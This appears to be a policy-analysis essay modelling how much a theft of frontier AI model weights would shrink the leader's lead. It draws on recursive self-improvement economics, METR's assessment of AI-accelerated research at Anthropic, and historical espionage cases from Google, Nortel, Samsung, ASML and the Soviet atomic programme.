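> 7 − 5 × e^(−12/12) = 7 − 5 × 0.368 = 5.2 months

The gap is halfway back, at 4.5 months, after a little over eight months. Over the whole first year, the leader is 3.8 months ahead on average, compared with 7 if there had been no theft. The result depends heavily on T:

| Time constant T | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 1 year | Gap after 2 years |
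|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.2 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| 12 months | 4.0 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| 24 months | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| No recovery | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A thief can't fall behind much faster than in the top row. If it makes no further progress, the gap grows by a month every month, and with T at 5 it starts out growing at exactly that rate. With T at 12, the gap starts out growing by 0.42 months a month, so the thief at first progresses at 58 per cent of the leader's pace. In the bottom row, the thief keeps up with the leader from the day its copy works.

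The lead could also fail to return because G has changed. If a government responded to a successful theft by concentrating its country's chips on one project, G might fall to 4 months. The gap would then be 3.3 months after a year and would never get back to 7. If instead American companies stopped distillation and G rose to 13 months, as the Institute for Progress estimates it would, the gap would pass 7 months a little over seven months after the copy started working and reach 9 months after a year.

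### Why a stolen head start fades

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation to AI. It tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. Researchers' labour raises efficiency, and earlier improvements can make the next discovery easier, or harder by using up the easy ideas.

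Cunningham and colleagues measure this second effect with an elasticity, here called E, which is the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent and everything else stays the same. If E is below 1, a one-off jump in efficiency raises the pace of discovery less than proportionally and matters less over time. If E is exactly 1, the advantage from the jump lasts, and if E is above 1, it grows. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found values well below 1.

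Cunningham and colleagues do not discuss theft, but their equations imply a recovery time. If theft lifts a thief's efficiency above the level it would have reached alone, the extra fades with a time constant, in months, of

> T = 12 ÷ [(1 − E) × ln g]

where g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year and ln is the natural logarithm. The estimates they collect for g run from 1.5 to 10, and one that covers every stage of model-building puts it at 3.5. At that rate, an E of 0.2 gives the 12 months used above. An E of 0.6 gives 24 months and an E of 0.8 gives 48. As E approaches 1, T grows without limit, which is the bottom row of the table.

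Head starts fade because research effort grows quickly. According to the figures Cunningham and colleagues cite, the stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and the staff of leading developers grows two- to threefold. A developer that triples its effort every year will do about twice as much research in the next year as in all previous years together. A head start lost to theft is part of that earlier research, so it shrinks relative to the total.

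This calculation assumes the thief gained the leader's methods. A thief with only the weights has a better tool but is no more efficient at building models than before, so it should fall back faster, closer to the top row of the table. It can learn something by studying the weights and training its own models on the stolen model's outputs, so a T of 12 months is a reasonable middle value between learning nothing and learning everything.

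### What pulls the leader away again

The leader's next model is usually well under way before anyone steals the current one. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026 and learned of three recent models that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August to September, and the third in September to October. If a thief had taken the first in July and needed two months to absorb it, Anthropic would by then have finished or nearly finished the second and been close to finishing the third. The thief could not have counted on a period in which both sides had the same model.

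The leader can also run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. The thief avoids using compute for either purpose on the stolen model but needs it for both on the next one. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in the early stage of training has been about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If so, a developer that can do very large training runs gains more from the same new methods.

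Much of the method stays behind when the weights are stolen. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version of its findings. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He has an interest in making Anthropic's secrets sound valuable, but he was also accepting criticism for withholding them.

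Experienced people matter for the same reason. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, compares AI to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, said that such a machine is hard to build even with stolen designs, and that keeping it running takes decades of experience held by teams of engineers. Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so the United States adds to its talent advantage partly at China's expense.

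Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which better models bring in revenue, revenue buys chips and data, and these produce better models. They think this loop is already at work inside individual companies. A thief that sold its copy cheaply could weaken the leader's loop by taking customers from the leader.

### What holds the gap down

Ideas leak out whether or not anyone steals a model, and the leader's later discoveries also help the thief. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a growth model with several developers, in which sharing improvements can make progress self-amplifying across the whole field, even if no single developer could achieve this. Theft is an involuntary form of this sharing. Some of the benefit could flow back, since American companies can learn from a thief that publishes its improvements.

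Staff who leave take knowledge with them. Lohn says the Chinese government has used inducements, such as the Thousand Talents recruitment programme, and coercion to bring AI researchers to China, and that American policies have driven some foreign researchers away. He also expects theft to become more useful over time, because companies are writing down practical knowledge that used to exist only in engineers' heads so that their AI systems can use it. A spy could then copy a developer's complete written record of how it trains its models.

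ChinaTalk points out that each further step in capability requires multiplicatively more compute, so American companies could give up a large share of their chips and lose less ground than people expect. For the same reason, extra compute would be of limited help to a leader trying to pull ahead again after a theft. On the Institute for Progress's figures, doubling its compute would gain the leader only about three months.

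The leader may also run into limits that give the thief time to catch up. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model-building more than others, which could produce short growth spurts. If two training steps each take 50 units of compute and AI cuts the first to 5, the total falls from 100 to 55, and even removing the first step would only bring it down to 50. Some steps also have a ceiling. For example, software that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. If the leader had already used up such gains, a thief going through the same spurt a few months later would narrow the gap.

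### When the stolen model can do research

All of this assumes that the leader goes on doing more research than the thief. The main objection is that theft might end this advantage if the stolen model can do AI research. The thief could have the model work out the methods that its weights do not reveal, write the software to run it on unfamiliar chips, and design its successor. The thief would then gain the leader's research speed as well as its current position, and the gap might never grow back. This is why Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the theft of such a model to wipe out the lead.

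Cunningham and colleagues' model supports part of the objection. They add a second route, which they call the core feedback loop, through which more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds further improvements. The total becomes

> E = effect of efficiency on further discovery + (effect of AI capability on discovery × effect of efficiency on AI capability)

As AI takes over more research, the second term grows and E gets closer to 1. T depends on how far E is below 1, so a theft's effect should last longer.

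Even with E above 1, though, the thief would not catch up. If both sides had the same chips and the thief were 2 months behind, it would go through the same acceleration 2 months later and stay 2 months behind. That 2-month gap would represent more and more progress as the acceleration went on.

The two sides do not have the same chips. A thief with a sixteenth of the leader's compute can run only a sixteenth as many copies of the model and a sixteenth as many experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt that allows a rough calculation:

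> speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour can be human or artificial. The two exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed, while doubling labour alone raises it by 46 per cent. The table applies the equation to a thief with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and as many good researchers as the leader, which is a generous assumption. Speeds are measured relative to the leader's speed with no AI help, which is set to 1. The last row shows a case where the leader's copies of the model do 100 times the work of its human staff.

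| Who does the research | Leader | Thief without the stolen model | Thief with it | Thief's speed as a share of leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People whose output the model doubles | 1.46 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 29% |
| AI alone | 12.6 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 6% |

The stolen model makes the thief 46 per cent faster in the first row and nearly three times as fast in the second. But the thief is slowest relative to the leader when AI does all the research. While people do the research, a country with few chips can partly make up for the shortage with good staff. Once copies of a model do it, the number of researchers also depends on chips, and the thief's talent stops helping.

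A thief could improve its position by putting all its chips into research. If the leader meanwhile put only a quarter of its own chips there and used the rest to serve customers, its sixteenfold advantage would shrink to fourfold, and in the last row the thief would move at a quarter of the leader's speed. A leader that slowed down for safety reasons would lose more of its advantage. ChinaTalk argues that followers would slow down too because they rely on American advances, but a thief with a research model would rely on them less.

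These speeds probably exaggerate how quickly the leader would pull away. At 29 per cent of the leader's speed, the thief would at first fall behind by 0.7 months every month, and Chinese developers have kept up much better than that. They borrow ideas, while the leader has to find harder ones. The equation also assumes that labour can partly replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the two could be strong complements, in which case more AI researchers would help little without the chips to test their ideas, and the thief would gain even less. They cite one attempt to measure this, which was inconclusive.

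### How much AI sped up research in 2026

The strength of the objection depends on how much AI already contributes. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining internal benchmark scores, compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes their findings at length, the main result was that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

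Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

The estimate is quite fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but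 METR treated this as very weak evidence because faster employees do not make a company faster by the same factor.

Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction during the autumn. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and humans still supervised the work.

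Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research produces two years of ordinary progress in one, and its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against this.

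On 10 November, in documents for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not claim to have observed a doubling in current models. Zinner notes that in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, Anthropic wrote that this model did not appear to meet the threshold. Outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind the decision.

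Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration comes from AI. He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute to test their ideas. After allowing for this extra compute, he puts AI's share below 50 per cent. If he is right, a thief that took the model without the compute would get less than half of the speed-up.

For now, AI mostly assists human researchers, as Anthropic's staff told METR, so the first row of the table fits late 2026 better than the second. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. A rough estimate based on engineers' reported gains is around 9 per cent.

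The core feedback loop would then have about 60 per cent of the strength it needs. If earlier improvements on their own neither helped nor hindered further discovery, E would be about 0.6, and a head start in methods would fade with a time constant of 24 months. If efficiency is also growing at twice the old rate, the time constant drops back to 12 months, because newer work overtakes the stolen head start sooner.

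The 9 per cent figure also gives an estimate of what a thief would gain from the weights alone. Suppose the theft saves 5 months, or about 6 points on the index at the pace of OpenAI's models. The stolen model would at first make the thief's researchers nearly 70 per cent more productive, provided the thief could run it as widely as its own models. This advantage would shrink to nothing over the 5 months as the thief's own programme caught up.

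This adds up to about one and a half months of extra research on algorithms. If algorithms account for half of all progress, as the AI Futures Project assumes, the thief's programme ends up a little under a month ahead of where it would otherwise have been. At 15 per cent per point, the lasting gain is about 1.4 months. Most of the 5 months saved would therefore disappear once the stolen model was no longer new.

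That conclusion may not hold for long. Cunningham and colleagues find the feedback has been getting stronger. METR saw no clear evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident because its view of them changed several times during the review. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the acceleration threshold has already been crossed and says a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. These extrapolations assume that a trend of a few months will continue unimpeded, but if they are even roughly right, a thief would gain far more research speed from a model stolen in late 2027 than from one stolen in 2026.

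### Total compute against a single model

In 2025 Heim predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that this would matter less than people feared. He compared AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on how many chips a country has. With roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could put ten times as many of them to work in drug development, logistics, robotics and AI research, and its economic advantage would compound over time.

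His forecast of parity was premature, since the best Chinese models were still months behind at the end of 2025. The argument applies even more to a stolen model. Theft could bring the thief close to parity overnight, but the thief could still run only as many virtual employees as its chips support.

The weak point is that the leader can also lose its compute advantage. Heim describes how the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC failed to check who its customer was and made about 3 million chip dies that reached Huawei through a front company. Together the dies gave China about as much computing power as a million NVIDIA H100 chips. If failures like this continued, the gap would recover to a lower level after a theft, or might not recover at all.

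Some harms also need only one model. An intelligence service does not need ten times as many AI workers as its opponent to break into foreign networks. Lohn told the commission that leading models had begun to provide a tactical advantage in cybersecurity, which gave China a new motive to steal them. Because Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public, he said, China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. The companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws that their models have found, which a thief inside their networks could take too.

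Even if the leader regained its seven-month lead within two years, that would not undo a break-in that happened in the first two weeks. The leader could use its larger number of chips to look for the same flaws and write repairs, but Lohn points out that installing repairs is the slow part. Some systems are difficult to shut down, and operators delay updates because a faulty one can crash their machines. Attackers can study a published repair to learn what it fixes, then attack anyone who has not installed it. He added that, as of April 2026, the danger of AI greatly increasing China's intrusions was still more hypothetical than real.

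## Espionage cases at technology firms: single thefts and lasting access

The growth models assume a single theft, after which the leader has years to rebuild its lead. Repeated thefts interrupt that recovery each time. A thief with persistent access to a developer's networks or staff can prevent the recovery altogether and also gets the methods used to build the AI models.

### How repeated thefts hold a lead down

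The earlier example had a normal gap G of 7 months, a gap A of 2 months just after the theft and a time constant T of 12 months. If the thief gets a copy of a newer model working every P months, the gap climbs along the same curve, drops back to 2 and starts again. The average over one such cycle is

> average gap = G − (G − A) × (T ÷ P) × (1 − e^(−P/T))

With a theft every six months, the average is

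> 7 − 5 × 2 × (1 − 0.607) = 3.1 months

| Time between thefts | Gap just before the next reset | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 12 months | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 6 months | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 months | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 month | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Continuous access | 2 | 2 |

A thief with continuous access stays behind the leader by the time it takes to absorb what it steals. The leader can widen that gap only by making its models harder to absorb or by ending the access.

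Over the first two years, the first theft reduces the average lead more than the next three combined. By itself it cuts the lead from 7 months to 4.8, and three more thefts at six-month intervals cut it to 3.1. The later thefts matter more after two years, because a leader that suffered only one theft would by then be 6.3 months ahead again.

The figures in the table are for a thief who always takes a model the leader has just finished. If the leader finishes a model every three months and the thief steals at a random time, the stolen model will be a month and a half old on average. Each theft then resets the gap to 3.5 months instead of 2, and with a theft every six months the average gap rises to 4.2 months. Irregular timing also helps the leader. If thefts of new models happen at random times but still average one every six months, the average gap is 3.7 months, because the lead recovers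 substantially during the long periods without a theft.

How often a thief succeeds depends on the developer's security. Romeo Dean's security forecast defines a company at a given security level as one with a 95 per cent chance of holding off the matching class of attacker for two months. If the attacker keeps trying and each two-month period is independent, the company has a 54 per cent chance of getting through two years without a theft. An average of one theft every six months corresponds to a one-in-three chance in each two-month period. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows whether any state has such odds against today's developers.

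### What lasting access adds to the files

In the last row of the table, persistent access means a steady supply of finished models. A thief inside a developer could also take information that the weights don't contain, such as records of past experiments and plans for the next model.

The thief could save a lot of computing power by using the records to skip experiments that had failed. With plans for the next model's design, the thief could write the software to run that model before the file arrived, and the absorption time might fall below two months.

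Better methods lengthen the time constant T in the formula, because the thief falls behind more slowly. The average gap depends only on the ratio of P, the time between thefts, to T, so doubling T has the same effect as halving P. With T at 24 months, a theft every six months gives an average gap of 2.6 months. A longer T also slows the leader's recovery after the last theft, so the effect continues after access ends.

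These benefits depend on the thief having people who can use the material. A large developer produces far more documents and code than a few analysts could read, and much of it makes sense only alongside the developer's own chips and tools. The documented cases mostly involve methods and know-how, and none involved a finished product that the thief could simply copy and run. They are therefore better evidence about lasting access than about the theft of a single model.

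### Google's AI infrastructure

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took secrets about AI but, judging by the charges, did not take a model. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. He downloaded the material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned in December 2023.

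These secrets could shorten absorption because they concern how Google trains and serves large models, though a company without Google's chips would have had to adapt them.

Ding produced little from the theft. While still at Google, he founded a Chinese start-up called Zhisuan, which he presented in Beijing in November 2023 at an event held by the investment firm MiraclePlus, according to The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document from that month that proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform of ten thousand chips. Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. But no public account describes a finished supercomputer, and prosecutors indicted Ding in March 2024, three months after he left Google.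 The case shows how long an insider can keep collecting files, but the venture had too little time to show what they were worth.

The courts have so far treated Ding's theft as theft for private gain. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions. According to Mint, he reasoned that the evidence could not prove Ding knew or intended, at the time of the uploads, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The judge let the trade-secret convictions stand and sentenced Ding to about a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing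 his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three affiliates, saying that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, and China's commerce ministry rejects any link between stolen secrets and the country's progress in AI. Mahmood (2026) wrote in April that the jury had convicted Ding of collaborating with Chinese intelligence officers, in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief from an American advocacy think tank. The Justice Department did not claim this when it announced the verdict.

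### Nortel

The Canadian company Nortel, once one of the world's largest makers of telecoms equipment, is the best-known example of lasting access. In 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers who appeared to be working from China had been inside its network since at least 2000 and had taken technical papers, research reports, business plans and emails. The newspaper relied heavily on Brian Shields, a former employee who had led the internal investigation. Nortel noticed the intrusion in 2004, but by his account it did little to remove the hackers, who kept their access for years. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 2009.

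Nobody has publicly established who received the documents, so the recipient's progress can't be measured. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei has often been suspected but has denied any part in the intrusion. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2020 that Huawei had hired about 20 Nortel scientists who had been laying the groundwork for 5G mobile networks. Hiring them was a legal and possibly better way to get some of the same knowledge. Nortel's failure doesn't show how much the hackers gained either, because the company had also gone through a collapse in telecoms spending and an accounting scandal.

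The case is useful mainly because of how long it lasted. A nine-year intrusion at OpenAI that ended in December 2026 would have begun before the company released its first GPT model. The thief would have had every generation since, along with the reasoning behind each.

### Samsung's memory technology and CXMT

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in Hefei, China, in 2016, makes DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. The benefit to a recipient is best documented in its case, although the size of that benefit is still disputed.

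In February 2016, after five years of research and 1.6 trillion won of investment, Samsung became the first company to mass-produce 10-nanometre-class DRAM (Shaik (2025), *Ten ex-Samsung employees arrested for leaking 10nm-class memory tech to China*). Korean investigators say that in September of that year a Samsung engineer surnamed Park copied the process specifications into 12 pages of handwritten notes, which ended up at CXMT. According to prosecutors, the notes covered hundreds of manufacturing steps, and CXMT adjusted the recipes to suit its own equipment. They say that in 2023 it became the first Chinese firm to produce DRAM of this class (Yang (2025), *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT*).

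By the prosecutors' dates, CXMT took about seven years to get from the notes to mass production, longer than Samsung had spent inventing the process. But CXMT also had to build a factory and hire a workforce from scratch. The dates are disputable, because the hardware site AnandTech reported in late 2019 that CXMT was already making DRAM on a 19-nanometre process. Counting to that product instead gives about three years. Either way, having the notes did not quickly give CXMT a working factory.

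The case resembles persistent access more than a single theft because CXMT received more than the notes. Jeon, a former Samsung employee who joined CXMT in 2016, told an appeal court that CXMT's chief executive at the time had threatened Korean staff to make them bring over Samsung's recipes and equipment information. Prosecutors also say CXMT got technology from SK Hynix, Samsung's Korean rival, through a supplier. According to DigiTimes, prosecutors say later development teams built on the first leak by reverse-engineering Samsung's designs.

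Jeon also testified that the leaked technology let CXMT skip years of research, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026). Jeon was in a position to know but had a reason to be helpful. The appeal court counted Jeon's testimony in a related case as grounds for a lighter sentence.

*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) gives a different explanation for the company's rise, tracing its technology to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed many of Qimonda's patents in 2019, and its leaders once claimed to have about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. It also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its parent companies and could tell CXMT's engineers which design choices to keep, something they could not learn from the documents. Hefei's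 government paid for about 80 per cent of the first phase and kept supporting the company through nearly a decade of losses. Wang and colleagues mention the Korean hires but think that engineers rather than documents have kept CXMT moving from one generation to the next.

Both accounts could be true. The Korean technology may have saved CXMT years on one generation, while the engineers and the money made later generations possible. Nobody can separate the two effects, because nobody knows how CXMT would have progressed without the leak.

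According to *Китай догоняет гигантов памяти NAND и DRAM без EUV-литографии* (2026), China was about five years behind in memory chips until recently, but Korea's semiconductor industry association has put the gap at two years in DRAM and three in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked chips that AI processors need. The Korea Herald's *Korea's memory fortress under pressure as China advances* cites experts who put the DRAM gap at two to three years. CXMT had 9 per cent of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and says its fifth-generation process is in mass production, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026).

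CXMT has caught up on older products but has not reached parity with its rivals. Wang and colleagues estimate that its cost per unit of memory is more than 30 per cent higher than its rivals' for DDR5, the current standard. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. Ten years after the first leak, CXMT is still some two years behind. Chip generations last much longer than AI models, so this gap does not translate directly into months of an AI lead.

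Korean courts have found Jeon guilty of leaking and using Samsung's 18-nanometre technology at CXMT, and in the autumn of 2026 the Seoul High Court cut his sentence from seven years to five (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*). Another former Samsung employee, Kim, received six years and four months in April after the Supreme Court ordered a retrial. He and the prosecutors could still appeal when The Straits Times reported the sentence (*Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*). Interpol has issued a notice for Park. The trials of the former Samsung executive who ran CXMT's second phase of development and several of his team leaders continue, so the claims about the later phases remain allegations.

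### Former ASML engineers

The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing people with knowledge of the project, that a team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen early that year. It could generate the ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

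ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its machines appeared in 2019. If the Chinese project meets either date, it will have gone from prototype to chips in three to five years, compared with ASML's eighteen. Part of that saving comes from knowing that the method works, and the team could also salvage parts from older machines. The project would still reach commercial chips nine to eleven years after ASML's customers did. The experience of a few people seems to have shortened the work greatly without closing the gap, which fits Andrew Lohn's point that such machines are hard to build even with stolen designs.

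Reuters relied on unnamed people, and hiring a rival's former staff is not in itself theft. In an older ASML case, though, a California jury found in 2018 that XTAL, a start-up founded by former ASML employees, had stolen secrets from ASML's software for preparing chip patterns. The court awarded ASML $845 million in 2019, but XTAL had already gone bankrupt. ASML later said that a related company, Dongfang Jingyuan, was marketing products in China that might infringe its rights, which suggests that the stolen method remained in use after XTAL's bankruptcy.

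### What is known about AI developers

No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. The known leaks of weights involved models behind the frontier. In early 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online after the company shared it with researchers, and in early 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models.

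The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and the company's executives believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government.

Several people claim that much more has happened. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, said on a podcast that he was 90 per cent sure Chinese spies were already inside both companies (NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*). He argued that the companies vet their staff much less strictly than defence contractors do, which suggests spying would be easy. He offered no public evidence that it has occurred, and no court or government has confirmed his claim.

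Mahmood cites a similar belief from a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which interviewed employees of AI developers. Some of them reportedly thought that states regularly steal frontier weights, but this is second-hand testimony about a suspicion. Mahmood also cites OpenAI's disclosure that a Chinese group had been trying to get into the company since at least 2024, which is evidence of attempts but not of a successful theft.

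The Financial Times report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's third security level cited two people familiar with the matter, according to Daily Sabah. Gupta explains that defences at this level can deter criminals but may not stop a sophisticated state-backed operation. Anthropic had conceded in its August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers. The company did not believe any other leading developer had reached that standard either. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do a lot more and should be required to. Weak defences make theft more likely, but they are not evidence that anyone has broken in.

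If Chinese developers had been receiving each new American model and needed two months to absorb it, their best models would trail by about two months. The measured gap is six or seven months, which is indirect evidence against a steady supply of weights that Chinese companies can quickly use. Spying is still possible, since a state might keep stolen models for its intelligence services, and a company that had to rely on Huawei's chips might need up to six months to serve one widely. Theft of methods alone would be even harder to detect this way, because the measured gap already reflects any help it gave.

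## Nuclear weapons: how many years spying saved

Historians can try to estimate how much time spying saved the Soviet atomic bomb program, because the United States and Russia have since opened many of their records. No such estimate is possible yet for the theft of an AI model. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test, and the device was a copy of an American design that spies had supplied. Most estimates put the time saved at one to two years. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because every estimate depends on a guess about when the Soviet Union would have succeeded without spies.

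### What the spies supplied

Soviet physicists had begun studying the bomb before Soviet intelligence learned of Western bomb research. In an interview for the Nuclear Museum, the historian David Holloway described an unpublished paper, written before Germany invaded in June 1941, in which Soviet scientists calculated that a bomb would need a critical mass of about 10 kilograms. The war then interrupted their work. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (Mackenzie and Spinardi, 1995) dates the first Soviet intelligence on Western bomb research to September 1941. According to the Carnegie Corporation (1995), Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet programme, later wrote that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research".

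The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who fled to Britain in 1933. According to the UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2020), he worked on the British bomb project from 1941 and on the American Manhattan Project from 1943. In New York he studied gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the kind of uranium used in bombs. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs.

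In June 1945 Fuchs gave his courier a description and detailed diagram of the plutonium bomb, which the United States tested in July and dropped on Nagasaki in August. The bomb worked by implosion, in which a shell of ordinary explosive squeezed a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction ran through it. Fuchs's own list of what he told the Soviets, which appears in the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*, includes the principle of the explosive lenses that focused the blast inwards, the approximate amount of plutonium, and plutonium's high rate of spontaneous fission.

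That last item saved the Soviets from a serious mistake. Los Alamos had planned a simpler plutonium bomb, in which a gun would fire one piece of plutonium into another. In the first half of 1944, its scientists found that plutonium from reactors gave off so many neutrons that the bomb would probably go off too early and fizzle. They abandoned the design in July, and colleagues had to persuade the director, Robert Oppenheimer, not to resign.

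Other spies filled gaps or confirmed what Fuchs had said. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, separately told the Soviets about implosion in late 1944, so their scientists could check his account against Fuchs's. David Greenglass, an army machinist there, drew sketches of moulds for the explosive lenses. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, handed over uranium samples and a written report. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) describes another spy, Oscar Seborer, whose role stayed hidden for 70 years.

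Stalin made the bomb a top priority in August 1945. Kurchatov's team started a small experimental reactor in December 1946 and a reactor that could make plutonium for weapons in June 1948. The first Soviet test followed 14 months later.

### Estimates of the time saved

The most detailed early estimate comes from *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It concluded that Fuchs, Greenglass, May and Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had fled to the Soviet Union, had together advanced the Soviet atomic programme by at least 18 months. The staff reasoned that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945, its own project would probably have been at least 18 months further on by 1951.

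The staff gave the example of uranium separation, for which the Americans had built three plants using three different processes. Gaseous diffusion had proved far superior, and Fuchs had worked on it, so the Soviets could avoid many of the Americans' mistakes and costly false leads. But the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so any time saved on uranium separation did little to bring forward the first test. The staff also counted Pontecorvo, although he fled in September 1950, a year after the test, and they had no proof that he had passed on anything earlier. Their 18 months is better read as an estimate of the time saved on the whole programme than on the first bomb.

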